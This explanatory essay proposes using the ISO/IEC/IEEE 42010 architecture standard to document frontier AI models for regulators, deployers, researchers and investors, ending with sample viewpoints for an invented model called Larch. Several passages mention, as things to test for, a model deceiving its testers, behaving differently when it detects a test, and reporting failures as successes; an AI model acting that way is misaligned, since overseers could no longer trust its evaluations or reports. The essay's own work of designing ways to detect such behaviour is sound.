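# Using the ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010 viewpoint standard to document frontier AI for different audiences, and reconciling the results

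## The architecture standard and the documents AI developers publish

ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010 is an international standard for describing the architecture of software, systems, organisations and other things people build. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publish it jointly. An author who follows it names the people and organisations with a stake in the thing described, lists what they want to know, and answers their questions in separate parts, each written to conventions stated in advance.

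Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, already write different documents about the same model for regulators, business customers, researchers and investors. The standard could serve as a template for this set of documents, because engineers wrote it for much the same situation, in which many readers have different questions about one complicated system.

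### Architecture and its description

The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software, systems and enterprise* (2022), defines an architecture as the fundamental concepts or properties of a thing in its environment, together with the principles that govern how people build and change it. An architecture description is a "work product used to express an architecture", meaning a document or set of documents that someone can date, store and hand over. One architecture can have several descriptions for different purposes, and they may differ in their readers, the period they cover or the setting where the thing operates.

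The standard sets requirements only for the description, not for what it describes, so a dangerous AI model could have a fully conforming description. A reader could conclude from conformance that the author had identified certain questions and answered them in a declared form, but not that the answers were reassuring.

The "entity of interest" is the standard's term for the thing being described. It can be a product, a service, a piece of software, a process, a technology or a whole enterprise, and the standard does not specify where one entity ends and the next begins. An author documenting a frontier model might therefore choose the trained model alone, or the product that customers use, with its standing instructions, content filters, tools and monitoring. The model may answer a harmful request in the laboratory, while a filter in the product blocks the same request. Two documents could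 then report different results and both be correct, so authors need to state which entity each document covers before readers can compare them.

The practice of describing one system in several views is older than the standard. In *Architectural Blueprints*, a repost of a 1995 paper, Kruchten (2020) begins by criticizing diagrams that try to show everything. A box on such a diagram might stand for a running program, a chunk of source code or a physical computer, and an arrow might stand for data flow or control flow. "Usually it is a bit of everything," Kruchten writes. Kruchten proposes the "4+1" model, which has four main views of a system and a fifth that ties them together.

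One of Kruchten's examples is an office telephone exchange. The logical view shows what the exchange does for its users, using abstractions such as a terminal, a line controller and a conversation. The process view shows which tasks run at the same time. One task scans idle telephones every 200 milliseconds, another scans active ones every 10 milliseconds, and a third interprets the changes. The development view shows how programmers divide the source code into modules, and the physical view shows which computers run which processes. A small exchange and a large one can share a process view but need different physical views.

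The "+1" is a handful of scenarios. In one, Joe lifts a telephone handset. The controller detects this and wakes the terminal, which has the controller emit a dial tone. Once Joe dials a valid number, the terminal opens a conversation. The scenarios are useful because they show whether the parts in the other four views work together, though, as Kruchten concedes, they repeat information from those views.

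Systems engineers begin with the physical view, end users and customers with the logical view, and project managers with the development view. Kruchten reports that the model succeeded on several large projects, but this is a practitioner's account and doesn't compare them with projects that used a single description.

The same paper describes an air traffic control system in which one category in the logical view, the gateway to external systems, was scattered over several layers of the development view. Kruchten found that the distance between those two views grew with the size of the project. Both views were correct, but two groups of people had divided the same software differently. Without a stated mapping between the views, a reader who expected a one-to-one match would have mistaken that difference for an error.

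### From IEEE 1471 to the 2022 edition

IEEE set up a planning group on architecture in August 1995 and a working group, which included Kruchten, the following April. The working group produced IEEE Standard 1471, published in October 2000 as a "recommended practice" for software-intensive systems, meaning systems whose design, construction, deployment and evolution depend in essential ways on software. ISO and IEC later adopted it through a fast-track procedure, numbered it 42010 and reissued it as *Systems and software engineering* (2007). According to the text, engineers had reached no reliable consensus on what a system's architecture was, how to describe it or what the description was for.

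The three bodies then revised it together. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2011) extended the standard from software-intensive systems to systems in general and added requirements for architecture frameworks, which are reusable sets of conventions for a particular field or community. It includes the 4+1 model as an example.

The second joint edition appeared in November 2022, and IEEE (2022) list it as the active one. Its most visible change is that "system of interest" became "entity of interest". ISO/IEC/IEEE say they made this change to match two companion standards and to let people describe things that are not systems. The standard changed less in substance than the new term suggests, because the 2011 edition already counted whole enterprises as systems and allowed uses outside its listed fields.

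The 2022 edition also defines two terms that the previous edition used without defining. A stakeholder perspective is a way of thinking about the entity, such as an owner's or a builder's. An aspect is a part of the entity's character, such as its structure or its function. A regulator and an investor would bring different perspectives to an AI model, and either might ask about aspects such as its training data and its behaviour in use.

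Some less prominent revisions matter more for AI documents. The 2011 edition built every view from "architecture models". The 2022 edition replaces these with "view components", which need not be models in the engineer's sense, so a view can more easily include written arguments and tables of test results. A viewpoint, the set of conventions behind a view, may now govern several views instead of exactly one. A new note lets an author treat one whole description as an element of another, which makes it easier to state how two separately published documents relate.

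### What the standard leaves open

The standard prescribes no process, method, notation, tool, format or medium for producing a description, so a description could be a database, a set of diagrams or a long PDF. It also has no fixed set of viewpoints. The 2011 edition states this explicitly in a note, and ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software, systems and enterprise* (2020), the draft of the current edition, has a similar one. Someone documenting an AI model would have to write or borrow the viewpoints.

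A more serious gap concerns completeness. ISO/IEC/IEEE state that the standard "does not explicitly address completeness or correctness" in the choice of what goes into a description. A reader can check both in part, they add, for instance by testing whether the elements are consistent with one another and whether each appears in a view. These checks cover only what the author has included. The 2020 draft requires an author to identify the concerns "considered relevant" and to record any known inconsistencies. If a developer never thought to ask whether a model could deceive its testers, or preferred not to ask, the description could be well organized and consistent but leave that question out.

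The standard neither requires nor permits "tailoring", so a claim of conformance has to meet all the requirements for the kind of thing claimed. A developer that adopted only the vocabulary and the practice of listing stakeholders might benefit a good deal, but could not claim to conform.

### What a frontier developer publishes

The best-known document is the system card, a public report that a developer issues with a model to describe its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, argues that system cards and similar documents, once minor supplements to technical papers, are now part of how a developer answers to the public for a model.

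A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what must happen if a model has them. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes such frameworks as assigning evidence to particular people, putting the remaining risk in front of someone with authority to decide, and making safeguards a condition of deployment. In a risk report, the developer applies similar reasoning at a particular point in time, arguing how likely its models are to cause severe harm, given the safeguards in place. One report may cover several models.

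The remaining documents have narrower readerships. A regulator filing gives a public authority the information that a law or agreement requires, often in confidence. Integration documentation is for deployers, the organisations that build on or use someone else's model. It explains how to connect to the model, what the model can and cannot do, and which uses the developer forbids. An investor prospectus describes the company and the risks of investing in it for people who may buy its shares.

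These documents differ in what 42010 calls their entity of interest. A system card usually covers one model release. A safety framework covers a decision procedure inside the company, and a prospectus covers the company itself, with its models as one source of revenue and liability. The claim "Our safeguards are effective" could therefore refer to a filter in a system card but to a corporate control in a prospectus. Much of the work of comparing these documents is finding out whether two sentences are about the same thing.

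### Whether anyone has applied 42010 to frontier models

As of December 2026, searches of arXiv and the wider web had found no case of a developer, regulator or researcher applying 42010 to a frontier model. The searches did not cover developers' and regulators' own files, so an internal or unpublicized use remains possible.

The nearest work concerns ordinary software with AI components. *RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) extends two popular ways of documenting software, the twelve-section template arc42 and the hierarchy of diagrams C4. Its additions include a register of the AI models in a system, a view of the data pipeline and a marked boundary between the parts that behave predictably and those that do not. For each crossing of the boundary, whoever documents the system must state the type of output, its confidence, how often the model changes and what happens when it fails. Larsen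 and Moghaddam note that these additions can be read as new concerns and viewpoints within 42010, which is close to what a template for frontier models would need.

Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their evidence is thin. Six software architects scored each template on whether it had a place for ten categories of information drawn from the EU AI Act's list for high-risk systems. The average for arc42 rose from 7.3 out of 20 to 18.5 with the extensions. A large rise was to be expected, because the extensions came with a mapping to that same list. The scores also measure only whether a template has a place for the information, not whether anyone fills it in truthfully or learns anything from it. The two production systems that Larsen and Moghaddam examined, Uber's Michelangelo and Netflix's Metaflow, are platforms for running machine learning inside a company, not frontier models.

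Other researchers have found the standard inadequate for AI. Heyn, Knauss and Pelliccione (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks*, conclude from a literature survey and workshops with eleven participants that 42010 cannot accommodate all the views an AI system needs, partly because nobody could foresee views on matters such as explainability when the standard was written. Larsen and Moghaddam summarise a survey of 61 experts as finding that the standard lacks viewpoints for AI. According to *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4* (2026), neither 42010 nor the popular templates prescribe a way to document the role, memory or tools of an AI agent, which is software that pursues tasks with some independence.

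The complaint that 42010 lacks viewpoints for AI is accurate but weaker than it looks, because the standard requires no particular viewpoints for any field. Authors can add their own, and *Software Architecture for ML-based Systems* (2021) had already suggested two, one for learning and one for data. The remaining problem is practical, because somebody has to write the AI viewpoints and then keep a growing number of views consistent. Heyn and colleagues address consistency with rules drawn from category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the relations between them, but they propose no AI viewpoints of their own.

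Interest in combining the two fields is nonetheless growing. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) offers a reference model for company computer systems run partly by AI agents, but it reports no empirical results and leaves integration with architecture standards to future work. The working group behind 42010 is also drafting a companion standard on reference architectures, and IEEE lists AI and machine learning first among the areas where it would apply.

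The case for using 42010 on frontier models therefore has to rest on what the standard requires, comparisons of the existing documents, and evidence from neighbouring fields, because there is no record of success with these models to draw on. The two most important questions are whether documenting a model separately for different readers reveals risks that a single account would leave hidden, and whether the separate documents about one model contradict one another.

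## Who counts as a stakeholder and how concerns are found

A developer that writes separately for regulators, customers and researchers has already judged who its readers are and what they want to know. The standard requires the developer to list these people and their questions explicitly. Anyone or anything left off the list will usually be missing from the documentation that follows.

### The definitions in the 2022 edition

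The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010 defines a stakeholder as a role, position, individual or organisation, or a class of these, "having an interest, right, share, or claim" in the entity of interest. Its examples include end users, suppliers, regulators, taxpayers and markets. A stakeholder doesn't need a contract with the developer or power over the system, because the definition covers people the system affects as well as those who control it. For a frontier model, that would include a novelist whose books are in the training data and a patient whose doctor consults a product built on the model.

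A concern is a "matter of relevance or importance to a stakeholder". One stakeholder can hold several concerns, and several stakeholders can share one. Most of the examples in the 2022 edition are questions, such as "What system behaviours are safety-critical?" and "What is the cost to operate?" Questions are useful because readers can tell when nobody has answered "Can the safeguards stop a determined expert?", whereas almost any text will fit under the heading "Safety".

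The 2020 draft tied every concern to the entity of interest. The final definition drops that restriction, and according to a note, a concern may instead be about an environment, a scenario or a use case. This suits AI because many concerns are about a situation more than the model itself, such as a hospital coming to depend on it. Concerns can also arise at any time from conception to retirement, so a list that is complete at release may need additions later.

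An author can sort concerns by stakeholder perspective, which is a way of thinking about an entity, and by aspect, which is a part of the entity's character. A person's training, role, culture or even peer pressure can shape a perspective. The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft treats perspectives as more subjective than aspects, because aspects come from agreement among experts in a field, but it acknowledges that people often confuse the two. One concern might be "Could someone steal the model's weights?", where the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A security engineer's perspective would lead them to think about how a theft could happen, and an investor's to think about what it would cost. Both could look into the same aspects, such as structure (where the company stores the weights) and organisation (which employees may copy them).

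Some stakeholders may want the system to fail. ISO/IEC/IEEE include people who object to it on political or environmental grounds, people who seek to disrupt its operation and people who want to destroy it. They suggest that an architect can meet political objections with a negotiated solution and threats with preventative measures. For a frontier model, this puts a campaign group that wants a pause in AI development in the same broad category as a thief who wants the weights. But the campaigners may be right about a danger, and an author who classed their objection as a threat would lose that information.

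### What the draft requires an author to record

The 2020 draft turns these concepts into a sequence of requirements. The published edition's contents page lists a separate clause for stakeholders and puts perspectives before concerns, so its wording may also differ from the draft's.

Under the draft, an author must state the purpose of the description and identify the stakeholders "considered relevant" to it, including those whose concerns are fundamental to the architecture. Examples include testers, competitors, adversaries and the public at large. The author must also consider identifying people whom the entity may affect now or in the future, through its construction, operation or retirement, or through its social, environmental, political or financial effects. The author does not have to include these people, only to consider them. A developer could think about workers whom a model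 might displace in five years, decide that they were not relevant to the description, and still conform to the draft.

The author then identifies the relevant concerns and links each one to the stakeholders who hold it, which lets outsiders check the links. For example, if a developer recorded "How often does the model fail on long tasks?" as a concern of deployers, deployers could reply that they care more about whether it fails without warning. The author must also identify the relevant perspectives and aspects and relate them to the concerns.

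There may not be enough time or money to address every concern. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010 draft advises listing the concerns that have not been addressed and describing them as areas of risk for decisions and for stakeholders' satisfaction. This advice appears in a note and uses "should", which marks a recommendation, so a developer could omit the list and still conform. For an AI model, the list could be one of the most valuable parts of the document, because a regulator would learn more from "We have not tested whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test" than from no mention of the subject.

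The draft also lets authors decide how finely to divide concerns. According to a note, specific concerns are more useful, but a developer could still give the whole public a single entry, "Is the model safe?"

### Finding concerns without a prescribed method

Elicitation means finding out what people want to know. The standard requires the results but, as with the rest of a description, leaves the method to the author. A description could conform whether its author held public hearings for a year or guessed the concerns in an afternoon. According to a note in the 2022 edition, people often identify concerns from prior knowledge and experience of the field, which is a weak basis when a system's abilities are new.

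A companion standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42020, *Software, systems and enterprise — Architecture processes* (2019), covers part of the gap. It sets a standard of performance for governing, managing, conceiving, evaluating and elaborating architectures, and for supporting activities. It also has a clause on tailored conformance, which 42010 rules out, so a developer might be able to adopt only part of it. But its processes are for architecture work in general, and a developer would probably still have to choose between interviews, workshops and public consultation.

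A checklist of aspects takes less effort to use. The author goes through aspects such as data, behaviour, connectivity and cost, and asks who would care about each and why. Some architecture frameworks arrange this as a grid, with perspectives as rows and aspects as columns, so that the author can spot empty cells and ask about them. ISO/IEC/IEEE say in the draft that familiar aspects help authors cover established concerns more systematically and find new ones, but warn architects not to let old aspects and perspectives overshadow concerns that nobody has expressed before. For example, a checklist written for early chatbots might include offensive language and factual errors but have no entry for a model that can operate a computer unattended for a day.

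The draft's annex suggests producing a few views on customary aspects, showing them to potential stakeholders, and identifying concerns from their reactions. Starting from concerns assumes that the author already knows who the stakeholders are, which ISO/IEC/IEEE consider infeasible for many complex entities. A developer might, for example, circulate a draft account of how a model remembers past conversations. A domestic violence charity could then point out the danger to someone who shares a device with an abusive partner, which the developer's engineers might never have considered. This works only if the draft reaches such a charity while the design can still change.

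### A first list for a frontier model

The table below applies these ideas to a hypothetical frontier model. It states seven concerns as questions and marks the groups most likely to hold each one. An author could produce a list like this without asking anybody.

| Concern | Regulators | Deployers | Independent researchers | Investors | Affected public | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the model help someone make a biological weapon? | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
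| Which requests get past the safeguards? | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| Will an update change how the model behaves in existing products? | | Yes | Yes | | | |
| How did the developer test the model, and could others repeat the tests? | Yes | | Yes | | | |
| What could a serious incident cost the company? | | | | Yes | | |
| Whose writing and personal data did the developer use for training? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
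| Who must put things right if the model's output harms someone? | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

Five groups ask about training data, but they want to know different things. A regulator may want to know whether the developer had a lawful basis for using the data, a novelist whether a particular book is in it, and an investor how large the damages could be. "We trained the model on publicly available data" is relevant to all of these concerns but would satisfy almost nobody. The author therefore needs viewpoints that specify what would count as an answer for each group.

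The groups also overlap. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) distinguish people who produce documentation from those who consume it, but note that the same team often does both. A compliance team may read the engineers' account of a system and then set out the limits the engineers must work within. Deployers also do both when they use a developer's documents to write instructions for their own customers.

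### What people want when researchers ask them

Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence about their use. They conclude that no single form of documentation can serve all stakeholders equally well. A technical report of more than 50 pages may suit AI researchers but overwhelm other readers, and a document written for compliance may offer deployers little practical help. They chose the papers for relevance instead of sampling systematically, and they leave documentation for general-purpose models largely to future research. Their conclusion supports writing for separate audiences but does not establish what each audience wants from documentation of a frontier model.

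There is some direct evidence about the concerns of regulators and civil society. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 13 people from civil society organisations and six attorneys who work on AI regulation, each in a one-hour online session between July and October 2023. Participants described the questions an ideal document would answer. They then chose a real document, such as a Google model card or a Microsoft transparency note, and read it, giving their reactions aloud. Finally, they discussed hypothetical scenarios for making such documents work better.

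The table above omits many of their questions. They wanted to know who had framed the problem the model was supposed to solve, which policy choices were made as part of seemingly technical decisions, how staff incentives had influenced development, and how much the company paid the people who labelled its data. One attorney objected that a model card on face recognition separated the discussion from the model's uses, "which is where the harms happen". Meta's explanation of how Instagram selects posts gave only some of the rules, and a researcher who suspected that the company had picked harmless examples asked for the full list.

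Kawakami and colleagues grouped the complaints into four barriers. Participants thought that the documents treated the people at risk as an afterthought, that companies published them for their more presentable models, that disclosure had become a substitute for action, and that some documents shifted responsibility for safe use onto users. Better answers to a longer list of questions would help with the first barrier but do little about the other three.

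Sixteen of the study's 19 participants were in the United States, and the systems they read about were narrower than today's frontier models. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part on moral grounds, so the sample may lack the harshest critics. The sessions still lend some support to showing people a first view. The participant who demanded all of Instagram's rules was looking at a partial list, and that demand is far more specific than a general request for transparency.

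For *Enhancing Architecture Frameworks by Including Modern Stakeholders and their Views/Viewpoints* (2023), Moin, Badii and colleagues asked a different population who has a stake. They interviewed four experts in 2021 and then ran an online survey, which 121 people entered and 61 answered at least in part. They identified 14 stakeholder groups and mainly propose adding data scientists and data engineers to existing architecture frameworks. The experts they interviewed added compliance engineers, privacy officers and ethics boards, and the survey respondents added testers and maintenance managers.

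The list grew each time the researchers asked more people, which is a good reason to consult people when identifying stakeholders. But all 36 respondents who stated an occupation worked in or studied technology. The list includes end users but no one else whom a system affects from outside, and it omits independent researchers and attackers. The researchers recruited through their own networks, and they acknowledge that some participants were colleagues or advisers of other participants.

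Moin and colleagues used the 2011 edition of 42010 and started from a gap they had identified through their own experience, although Larsen and Moghaddam appear to summarise their survey as finding that the standard lacks viewpoints for AI. Most of the survey's reported results are about notation. For instance, respondents preferred mathematics for communication among data scientists and text documents for communication with compliance staff. These preferences are useful for designing a document, but not for identifying what either group wants to find out.

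Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) provide the most developed set of questions for different roles. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they propose a way for outside experts to assess both an AI system and the process that produced it. They divide stakeholders into leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and impacted communities. Deployers are the staff who pilot a system and fit it into existing work, not a customer company. The assessor asks leaders whether they formally assessed the system's value, developers how they chose their performance measures, and end users how they turn its output into a decision. The assessor also elicits concerns directly by having participants say what someone in their role should ask at each stage of the system's life.

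The researchers tried this on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four employees about a tool that labelled business documents. A leader said the project came from the firm's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI. A designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for", and the firm never deployed it. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance. One end user wanted concrete information about its effects on people but had no way to get it. Six outside experts also judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation, and most considered it sound.

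Kim and colleagues describe this evidence as exploratory. They tested their own framework, revised it between the two cases, and did not compare it with a single questionnaire for everyone, so the separate questions may not explain the results. One expert considered the framework less applicable to general-purpose AI. A frontier model would also have far more kinds of end user than a housing agency.

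Nobody from the impacted communities took part in either trial, although they are one of the six roles. An end user at the housing agency doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The protocol has two main questions for impacted communities, one about how the model might affect them and one about their part in assessing it. Someone who does not know that a model helped to decide their application could not answer either question. No one was interviewed or surveyed as an investor or attacker in any of these studies, so the columns for those two groups in the table are still guesses.

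### The hard cases

A developer may overlook a whole group of stakeholders, and a consistency check will not reveal the omission. The assurance trials show how easily people are left out, even when they appear on the researchers' own chart. A partial remedy is to publish the stakeholder table, invite additions and date each revision. This would take little effort, though it would favour organisations with the time to read such tables.

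More openness creates a different problem when a reader is also an adversary. Researchers and attackers both want to know which requests get past a model's safeguards, and a full answer would help both equally. The ISO/IEC/IEEE advice on adversaries covers how to change the architecture to reduce the threat, but not how much of the description to release. Since one architecture may have several descriptions, a developer could say publicly that testers had found a way around a safeguard and give the method only to trusted researchers and to authorities with a legal right to it.

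Developers can also use security as an excuse for withholding information. Participants in Kawakami and colleagues' study thought that company lawyers would discourage staff from recording harmful uses, because the record could create liability. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar motives from interviews with 17 developers who document generative AI models on open platforms such as Hugging Face. Some withheld details of their training data because it might include unlicensed material, and one worried about helping competitors. A reader who finds a gap in a public document cannot tell which of these motives explains it. If developers recorded each concern, who holds it and why they withheld the answer, readers could at least challenge the reason.

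The developer also decides which concerns are relevant. A note in the 2022 edition refers to concerns "determined by the architect as relevant", and a frontier model's architect will normally work for the company that sells it. This has an advantage, because the developer knows the model best and may see dangers that outsiders don't know enough to ask about. But the interviews by Tang and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes put convenience ahead of importance. One developer said he would choose "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document". Another tested for bias with a popular benchmark because it was easy to run and allowed comparison with other models. He left out hallucinations, the falsehoods that a model presents as fact, partly because he rarely saw companies test for them.

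Two of these developers said their sections on bias and limitations had attracted almost no interest from readers, which gave them little reason to do more. Developers were also unsure whether the maker of the original model, the person who adapted it or the deployer should document a given risk, and some left the task to one of the others. Only two of the 17 worked on foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, and frontier companies have far more staff for testing. Developers there are probably also tempted to report what a familiar benchmark can measure, but this study cannot show how strongly.

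One requirement in the 2020 draft could limit the developer's discretion, because an author must consider the recommendations from previous evaluations of the architecture and explain any departure from them. For example, if an outside evaluator had urged a developer to examine whether its model behaves differently when it is being tested, the developer would have to follow that recommendation in the next description or explain why it had not. The requirement limits the developer only if an outsider has had enough access to make such a recommendation.

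## Viewpoints and views

Once a developer has listed the concerns, it has to decide what would count as an answer to each one. Under the standard, the developer sets out those decisions in a viewpoint and gives the answers in a view. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is useful.

### How the two terms differ

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010 defines a viewpoint as a "set of conventions for the creation, interpretation and use of an architecture view". A view is the portion of an architecture description that results from applying those conventions to one particular thing. For example, a viewpoint might require every report of an attack on a model's safeguards to give the number of attempts, the model version and whether the content filter was on. A view that followed it might report 12 successes in 400 attempts against version 3, with the filter on.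 The viewpoint contains no facts about any model, so other developers could use it too.

The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft of 2020 explains the difference with two comparisons. In the first, a viewpoint is to a view as a programming language is to a program. People can write many programs in one language, and a program can follow all of the language's rules and still give the wrong result. Similarly, a view can follow its viewpoint exactly and still contain a false number.

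The second comparison is with a map and its legend, which explains the scale, colours and symbols. Without the legend, someone might mistake a railway for a river. Similarly, a reader who sees "94% safe" in a model's documentation could misread it unless the developer explains what the percentage counts.

*Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (2026) concerns engineering projects in which people and AI agents work from shared models instead of separate documents. It treats a viewpoint as the specification of a database query and a view as the result. An AI developer that kept all its test results in one database could run the same query after each update and get a new view that follows the same conventions.

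In the approach the draft calls "projective", the architect derives every view from a common source by a routine procedure. In the "synthetic" approach, the architect builds the views and integrates them afterwards. The standard allows both, but the synthetic approach probably leaves more room for disagreement, particularly when lawyers write one document and engineers another.

### Framing a concern and addressing it

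A viewpoint frames a concern, and a view addresses it. According to a note in the ISO/IEC/IEEE 2022 text, to frame a concern means "to shape, compose, give expression to" it, and framing a concern differs from addressing it much as framing a problem differs from solving it.

For example, framing the concern "Which requests get past the safeguards?" requires deciding which requests count as harmful, who will attack the model, how long they will have and what counts as success. These choices can determine the result. Attackers might succeed in 30% of attempts if success means obtaining any forbidden detail, but in 2% of the same attempts if it means obtaining complete and usable instructions. The view then addresses the concern by reporting the results of the attempts.

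A note in the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft suggests that a viewpoint can serve as a contract, in which the architect and the stakeholders agree on the conventions before the detailed work begins, to reduce surprises. Such an agreement could stop the developer of a frontier model from choosing a favourable definition of success after seeing the results, much as medical researchers register their outcome measures before a trial starts. But the note is only a suggestion, so a developer could conform to the draft without asking any stakeholder to agree.

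The draft requires at least one viewpoint to frame each identified concern and at least one view to address it. It then weakens the second requirement by stating that limited resources or other constraints "can lead to focus on a subset", so a description could frame a concern that no view addresses.

Each view must also record known issues with respect to its viewpoint, including risks, unresolved matters and deviations from the conventions. If a viewpoint specified 100 hours for attackers and they got only ten, the developer would have to record this in the view.

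### What a viewpoint specification contains

A viewpoint specification is the written record of a viewpoint's conventions. Under clause 8.1 of the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft, it must include or refer to:

- the concerns that the viewpoint frames;
- the relations among the components of a view;
- any stakeholder perspectives associated with the viewpoint;
- the aspects that refine the concerns;
- the typical stakeholders who hold the concerns;
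- the model kinds and legends that authors must use;
- any sources.

The published edition has a clause with the same number and title, though its wording may differ. The draft also recommends that a specification identify view methods and any rules for relating one part of a description to another. When an author applies the viewpoint to a real entity, the stakeholders identified in the description of that entity replace the typical ones.

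A template in the draft's annex adds a name, an overview, examples and notes. It also suggests documenting the issues for which a viewpoint is not appropriate, which the draft calls "a good antidote for certain overly used viewpoints". Documenting these issues is optional, but it would be especially useful for AI, where readers may take a score on a popular benchmark as evidence for claims it does not support.

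A model kind is a category of model with its own conventions, such as threat models, activity models or economic models. "Model" here means a representation that an architect makes, not a trained AI model. A threat model of a frontier AI company might show who wants to steal the weights, how they could reach them and which controls make that harder. The model kind's specification would define what each box and arrow means, which addresses the confusion that Kruchten complained about in 1995.

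A legend gives the conventions for material that is not a model, such as a table of scores or a record of expert opinion. In the published edition, legends can also document models. Much of a system card consists of test results and written judgements, so an author documenting frontier AI would probably need legends more often than diagrams. The legend for a table of scores might state that each figure is the share of tasks the AI solved at its first attempt, and that an empty cell means "not tested" instead of zero.

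View methods are instructions for working with views. The draft describes three categories and notes that there may be others. Construction methods, which include templates, rules of thumb and step-by-step guidance, are for preparing a view. Interpretive methods help readers understand it. Analysis methods are for checking a view, reasoning from it or making predictions.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model could help a novice with dangerous biology. A construction method might be to switch off the safeguards, give the model suitable tools and allow several attempts at each task. An interpretive method might be to treat failure as evidence only that these testers could not draw out the ability. An analysis method could be to compare novices who had the model with novices who had only a search engine, and calculate the difference and its margin of error.

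### Dividing documents by concern, audience or object

In 42010, a viewpoint is defined by the concerns it frames, and the definition doesn't mention an audience. The standard is easy to misread as a call for one document per audience, such as a regulator's viewpoint and a customer's viewpoint. *Architecting Data-Intensive Applications* (2024), for example, describes a viewpoint as containing "model kinds framing particular concerns for a specific audience of system stakeholders". The mistake is understandable, since the standard's own draft includes a request for authors to list the expected audiences for a view.

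The difference matters because the association of concerns with stakeholders is generally "many-to-many", according to a note in the ISO/IEC/IEEE draft. In the earlier table of concerns for a frontier model, four groups wanted to know which requests get past the safeguards. An author who organized the description by concern could frame that question once and answer it in one view, while one who organized it by audience might answer it four times, perhaps defining success differently each time.

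Audiences still affect how a view is presented. The draft allows an author to present one view differently to different stakeholders, so a regulator could receive the full table of attacks and the public a one-paragraph summary. The standard also permits, but doesn't require, separate documents for particular audiences, since one architecture can have several descriptions. An author who wrote separate documents would still have to show which concerns each one covered.

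A third option is to divide documentation by object. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides separate templates for data, models and applications, designed to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for technical documentation. Whoever is responsible for a component documents it, and others refer to that documentation. An application's documentation should refer to the documentation for the models and datasets it uses, while references in the other direction are optional. A team can therefore document a dataset once even if five products use it.

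This becomes awkward in an example from Lucaj and colleagues, in which an online retailer was developing a system to recommend clothing sizes from customers' photographs. Most people in a dataset of skin tones had light skin, according to its documentation. A neural network that turned photographs into silhouettes performed similarly across genders and skin tones, according to separate documentation, but there was a detectable difference between body shapes. Even for the worst-served shapes, the average error was smaller than the typical error of a trained person taking measurements. Lucaj and colleagues warn, however, that small errors can grow as they pass through the rest of a system, so the developer should also test the whole application.

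A reader would have to combine information from three documents to learn whether this system worked equally well for everybody. Dividing the documentation by concern could put the facts about the dataset, the silhouette results and the test of the whole application in one fairness view. Dividing it by audience would give the retailer's managers, its customers and a regulator each an account written for them, but the retailer would have to keep all three consistent.

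Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people about the templates, mostly researchers and developers in industry, plus two legal academics. Eight raised duplicated information across the templates as a problem. The team responded by colour-coding the parts of the application template that should be taken from the other two. Seven worried that such comprehensive templates would overwhelm someone with one specific task. Because everyone assessed the same division into three templates, the study can't show whether a different division would have caused less duplication.

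A frontier developer could combine the three approaches. Engineers would record facts about each object once, authors would assemble those facts into views that address particular concerns, and editors would present the views differently to each audience. The standard already supports the first two steps, because one component, such as a table of test results, can belong to several views. The ISO/IEC/IEEE draft suggests that this sharing avoids repetition and makes inconsistency less likely. The arrangement seems sensible, but neither the draft nor Lucaj and colleagues test it.

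### Three viewpoints for an invented model

Suppose a developer plans to release Larch, a frontier model that business customers will use over the internet. A content filter checks requests before they reach Larch and answers before they reach customers. The three short viewpoint specifications below cover concerns that a regulator, a deployer and an independent researcher might have. Each viewpoint is named after the concerns it covers because other groups may share them.

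The first is a weapons misuse viewpoint, mainly for a regulator's questions.

- Questions: Could Larch help someone without expert training make a biological weapon? How much effort does it take to get past the safeguards? What finding would lead the developer to restrict or withdraw the model?
- Evidence required: Results from novices who attempt relevant but harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with Larch and half with only a search engine. Results from attackers who did not build the safeguards, with the hours they spent and every success. The written rule for restricting the model, and the name of the person who applies it.
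- Conventions for reading results: Each result states the version of Larch and whether the filter was on. "No successful attack in 300 hours" means that these attackers failed in that time, not that the safeguards are unbreakable. A low score counts as evidence of inability only if the testers describe how they tried to raise it.
- Not suited to: Judging everyday reliability, or ruling out success by attackers with more time, money or skill than the testers.

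The second is a reliability and change viewpoint, mainly for a deployer's questions.

- Questions: How often does Larch complete tasks like ours? When it fails, does it say so? Will an update change how our existing product behaves?
- Evidence required: Success rates for each type and length of task. A count of failures that Larch reported and failures that it presented as successes. Results from the old and new versions on the same tasks before each update.
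- Conventions for reading results: A success means that the work passed a check written before the test. Every rate comes with the number of tasks and a margin of error. Results apply only to the stated version and settings, with the filter on.
- Not suited to: Deciding whether Larch is safe to release, or predicting its performance on kinds of task that nobody tested.

The third is an evaluation methods viewpoint, mainly for an independent researcher's questions.

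- Questions: How did the developer test Larch, and could others repeat the tests? Does Larch behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested? Which tests did the developer run but leave out of its public documents?
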